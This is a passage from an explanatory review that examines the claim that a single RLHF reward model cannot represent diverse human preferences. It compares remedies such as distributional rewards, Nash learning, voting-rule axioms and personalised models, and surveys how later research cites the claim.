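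They also tried it on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness labels, measuring the share of variation in scores that came from the answers themselves rather than from hidden differences in how people judged them. For the normal-distribution version, the share was 0.89 on helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 on harmlessness labels alone, and 0.53 on the mixture. The lower share on the mixture shows that the method detected the conflict between the two standards without being told which standard each label followed.

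They scored each answer by the bottom 1% of its score distribution. Under this rule, the other version of the method, which spreads probability over a fixed list of scores, rated the harmful answer higher on 13.4% of the trick prompts, compared with 25.1% for an ordinary reward model trained on the same mixture. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. When they scored answers by the mean instead, this version rated the harmful answer higher 32.1% of the time, so the improvement came from the cautious scoring rule.

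This is still RLHF with a single reward function for the policy, but an answer now scores badly if even a small share of the labels suggest a strong objection. That makes sense for instructions that could cause harm, but on the meat question it could let a small group block an answer that most people want.

### Remedies that replace part of the procedure

Nash learning from human feedback drops the score. As Halpern and colleagues describe it, developers train a model to predict which of two answers people prefer, then look for the policy with the best worst-case win rate against any other policy. By the survey's definition, this is not RLHF because there is no reward model.

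Nash learning can represent a pattern of preferences that no set of scores can. Suppose three equal groups rank three answers as A > B > C, B > C > A, and C > A > B. Two-thirds of people then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Without a KL penalty, Nash learning would give each answer a third of the time.

When one answer beats every other, however, the policy always writes that answer. In the earlier example with a 55% majority, A beat both other answers, so a policy trained with Nash learning would always write A. Leaving RLHF for Nash learning would therefore make the 45% who ranked A last worse off, because the pooled reward model put their favourite first.

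Nash learning offers a better guarantee about average benefit. Halpern and colleagues report a result by Gölz and colleagues for people who value each answer between 0 and 1 and choose by the Bradley-Terry model. The result concerns the ratio of the highest average value any policy could achieve to the average value the trained policy delivers. It depends on η, which measures how reliably people choose the answer they value more. With one comparison per person, the worst-case ratio for any method is at least about η/2 when η is large, and Nash learning achieves this bound. For RLHF without a KL penalty, the worst-case ratio is at least about η, which is twice as bad. Even the best method can therefore deliver much less average value than is possible when it learns only from such comparisons.

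Developers can also write principles and have an AI model judge outputs by them, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI. This method can still use a reward model and reinforcement learning, but the AI's judgments are not human feedback in the survey's sense. Casper and colleagues note that people still influence the result by writing the prompts and producing the AI model's training data. They also cite three experiments in which people disagreed with AI feedback up to 10%, 22% and 46% of the time.

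Written principles let people see and dispute choices that a pooled reward score would hide. But Halpern and colleagues point out that choosing the principles also requires combining people's preferences, and that someone must still use discretion when principles conflict. A developer might adopt one principle against giving verdicts on contested moral questions, which would favour Ben, and another for answering directly, which would favour Ana. The developer must still decide which one applies when a user asks whether it is wrong to eat meat.

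## How other researchers have received the claim

The survey lists many problems, so a paper that cites it may not be citing this claim. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, discusses diversity among annotators at length but cites the survey for a different point, that a model's outputs may lean towards unrepresentative views. Three other papers cite it for the difficulty of serving people with diverse preferences, each in a line of background. These researchers accept that the problem exists, but their citations don't show that they examined the argument.

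### Accepted as a starting point

*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) lists open problems drawn from Casper et al. and other surveys, including "challenges of developing a single reward function for diverse users". This wording is weaker than Casper et al.'s claim that one reward model cannot represent diverse preferences, since researchers might overcome a challenge. Dai and Fleisig divide a reward model's work into two tasks: predicting how people would judge answers that nobody has labelled, and combining the judgments of people who disagree. They argue that RLHF researchers have worked almost exclusively on the first, and that social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting and other collective decisions, can help with the second.

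They also warn against applying its results unchanged. An election has a fixed list of candidates, and theorists often assume that every voter ranks all of them. In RLHF, the possible answers are endless, each annotator sees only a few, and the result must be a score that also works for new answers. Adapting a concept from the theory can change its meaning. A Condorcet winner is an option that a majority prefers to each of the others. Dai and Fleisig's version for reward models compares people's average rewards instead, so an option that 40% love could beat one that 60% slightly prefer.

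Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can meet every condition on a short list of reasonable ones. Dai and Fleisig call it naive to conclude from this that direct public input is unworkable, since different conditions matter for different decisions.

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, also cite the survey for this claim, but treat it as a matter of degree. Their example is a cycle of the kind that Nash learning can represent, in which two-thirds of annotators prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Under the Bradley-Terry model, each preference requires a score gap of ln 2. The three gaps would add up to 3 ln 2, but score gaps around a cycle always add up to zero, so no scores can match the labels. A reward model too crude to tell A from C would not capture the whole cycle,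 but it also could not predict which of the two people prefer. More detailed representations therefore reduce the error from failing to distinguish responses, but expose more of the error from cyclic preferences. In tests on synthetic data and three real datasets, total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

This total measures how badly the scores fit the pooled percentages, not the harm that worries Casper and colleagues. A reward model that matches a 70–30 split exactly has zero error, even if the trained policy almost never gives the 30% the answer they want.

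*Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on the governance of advanced AI, repeats the survey's sentence almost word for word as an established fact. It adds that the problem is "rooted in social choice theory", which the survey's paragraph on diversity does not mention. It argues that no single reward function can align with every group when their preferences conflict. This argument from conflict applies to any shared policy, whereas the survey argued mostly from pooling. The paper also extends the problem to Constitutional AI, arguing that training still reduces the written principles to one score per answer.

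### A choice of voting rule

Other researchers ask which rule a developer should use to combine preferences. Conitzer and colleagues argue for this approach in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024). Dai and Fleisig, writing at the same time, describe the paper as a proposal to evaluate methods by axioms, with an emphasis on those related to how voters behave. Axioms are formal conditions that a good rule should satisfy.

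Halpern and colleagues argue that when annotators inherently disagree, fitting a reward model is a collective decision as well as a statistical estimate. They grant that treating annotators as interchangeable has worked well on tasks where people mostly agree. On other tasks, they want developers to state and defend the rule they use to combine preferences. Ordinary fitting then looks more like an unstated use of the Borda count than a failure to represent people. Critics of that voting rule complain that it rewards blandness.

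Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, study reward models that score an answer by a weighted sum of fixed features. They add a separate correction to each score and calculate the smallest total correction that satisfies two axioms. The first is that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer must get the higher score. The second is that the same must hold if a majority prefers it, except where majority preferences form a cycle.

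Some of that loss is unrelated to diversity. In one of their examples, three answers have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2. A weighted sum can rank them only in ascending or descending order, so it can't produce four of the six possible rankings. A developer with one annotator would have the same problem if that person liked the middle answer best. The corrections also can't be calculated for new answers, so a developer could deploy only the weighted sum. On a real dataset, a version of the method designed for this limitation produced weighted sums that broke the axioms 16% less often than those from ordinary fitting.

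Casper and colleagues object that a single reward model favors the majority, but the second axiom proposed by Nasipuri and colleagues requires the majority to win. Although both groups criticize ordinary reward models, a developer who followed the axiom would do nothing for the 30% who want Answer B.

### A question of what to estimate

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a review written for statisticians, do not cite the survey but agree that ignoring differences among annotators can bias the reward model. One common remedy they describe gives each annotator a reliability β:

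P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

All annotators share the same scores r. A careful annotator has a high β, and one who clicks at random has a β of zero. This model works if people disagree because some are careless. But if the shared scores favour Answer A, the model can fit Ben's consistent choice of B only with a negative β, which would mean he also prefers the worse answer on every other question. If β can't be negative, consistent dissenters will tend to get a low β, as if they were unreliable, and their choices will count for less.

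Casper and colleagues recommend work of this kind as one way to reduce the majority-rule problem. They cite *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023), which Rachel Freedman, one of the survey's authors, co-wrote. Liu and colleagues classify that paper as using the reliability model. Adjusting for reliability can reduce the influence of careless annotators, but it doesn't protect a minority with different values.

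Liu and colleagues say that the central difficulty is deciding what to estimate. A developer might want the average person's reward, the reward of a particular group, a separate reward for each person, or a compromise that still works when people disagree. Casper and colleagues do not say which of these would count as representing a society, and their claim depends on the answer because a single function can express an average but can't match every person's ranking.

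### Defences of a single reward

In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) cite Casper et al. among works that recognise the problem of varied preferences, but argue that a policy serving a mixed population should maximise a single reward, the average across user types. Adding a constant to all of one group's scores doesn't change the group's predicted choices, so they argue that it shouldn't change which answer wins overall. Under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of the groups' scores meets this requirement, which rules out the max-min rule. They favour weighting people equally because unequal weights would need a strong justification.

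One of their examples shows how an average can protect a minority. Ninety percent of users value one answer at 0.5 and another at 1. The remaining 10% value the first at 0.5 but find the second offensive and value it at −10. The first answer has the higher average, 0.5 against −0.1. But if people choose by the Bradley-Terry model, they pick the second 56% of the time, so a reward model fitted in the usual way scores the second higher. The minority loses because of how the developer fitted the reward, and a different single reward would have protected it.

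Shirali and colleagues confirm that developers can't learn this average from anonymous labels. The argument about constants also applies only to rules that use each answer's raw scores on their own. A developer could first shift each group's scores so that a refusal scores zero, then apply the max-min rule. Adding a constant to a group's scores would then make no difference. The developer would have to defend that choice of zero, just as they must defend the choice of equal weights.

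Shirali and colleagues defend a single reward as a training target, but they say that nobody should use the trained policy to represent what a population wants. They describe the policy as a functional tool for making decisions. They also concede that the choice of rule is a social and policy question, and that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.

Coyne questions whether a reward model should represent society in the first place, and distinguishes three roles that annotators might have:

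- **Extension:** they apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider.
- **Evidence:** they supply information about facts or about a community's standards.
- **Authority:** they decide on the public's behalf, as a representative sample of it.

Coyne writes that worries about diversity are "simply misplaced" if annotators only extend the designers' judgment, and that developers can then treat disagreement as noise. Ouyang and colleagues described their own project this way, saying they were aligning the model to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". The survey's fourth step, that disagreement treated as noise may be important, is much weaker for a project like theirs. Coyne also offers another explanation for the low agreement rates behind the second step. Annotators who must pick the "helpful" answer may not know whether to apply the company's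 standard, their own or the community's.

But Coyne thinks the extension role suits only some matters, such as style, where a company has a claim to decide how its product talks and should answer for the result. For politically controversial questions, Coyne recommends the authority role, since leaving them to a few designers risks elitism and paternalism. The survey's concern therefore applies to the questions where people's values differ most. Coyne adds that a company would mislead people if it claimed the authority of a representative public while keeping only annotators who agreed with its staff.

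These disagreements are about the right rule and the purpose of annotation. Neither is an argument that the problem is tractable, in the survey's sense, rather than fundamental.

### Personal models instead of a shared one

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, does not cite the survey but goes further. Gârbacea argues that training on combined preferences serves an average user who may not exist, so models should learn what each person prefers.

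Gârbacea invokes Arrow's theorem but cautions that its formal conditions don't transfer directly, because the theorem concerns rankings of discrete options, while RLHF fits continuous scores with a probabilistic model. Gârbacea draws only the broader lesson that every way of combining conflicting preferences favours some values over others. The paper's conclusion omits this caution and refers to "the impossibility of principled preference aggregation", which is too strong because a rule can favour some values and still be principled if its users say which values and why.

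The paper also describes the risks of personal models. A model that knows a user's biases and weaknesses could manipulate them, keep confirming what they already believe, or infer their political views and health conditions from harmless-looking preferences. By satisfying people's current values too well, it could also discourage them from reconsidering those values. Gârbacea replies that shared models influence people too, and cites research in which the number of essays that stayed neutral on contested questions rose by nearly 70% after extensive use of language models. That figure alone doesn't show that combining preferences caused the increase.

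Another objection is that regulators could not audit billions of differently behaving models or hold anyone accountable for them. Gârbacea answers with "bounded personalization", in which each user could have a preferred tone and level of detail, but standards of factual accuracy and safety would be the same for everyone. Value-laden topics like the ethics of eating meat would fall in between and need safeguards such as transparency and user control. Shirali and colleagues also give truth and safety as reasons to prefer a shared policy.

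Someone still has to set these boundaries for everyone, and Gârbacea proposes doing so through open deliberation that people can contest, much as legal systems make rules for citizens with different values. With personal models, people would have fewer questions to decide together, but they would still have to decide what counts as harm, on which they also disagree.

### Overlapping authors

Some support for the claim comes from two of its own authors, Anand Siththaranjan and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who later in 2023 co-wrote the paper that connected reward models to the Borda count. That paper's theorem has independent backing because its mathematics is much older than RLHF. Shirali and colleagues also prove a version for direct preference optimization, which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. But the theorem describes the effect of pooling people's preferences,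 which is a narrower question than whether any single reward could represent a society.

Rachel Freedman co-wrote both the survey and the paper by Conitzer and colleagues. Shirali and colleagues list four works that recognise the problem, including the survey and a 2024 review led by Usman Anwar, who also co-wrote the survey. In the research on voting rules, Ariel Procaccia co-wrote *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, the paper by Shirali and colleagues, and the review by Halpern and colleagues. The works by Dai and Fleisig, by Dong and colleagues, by Coyne and by Gârbacea have no authors in common with the survey.
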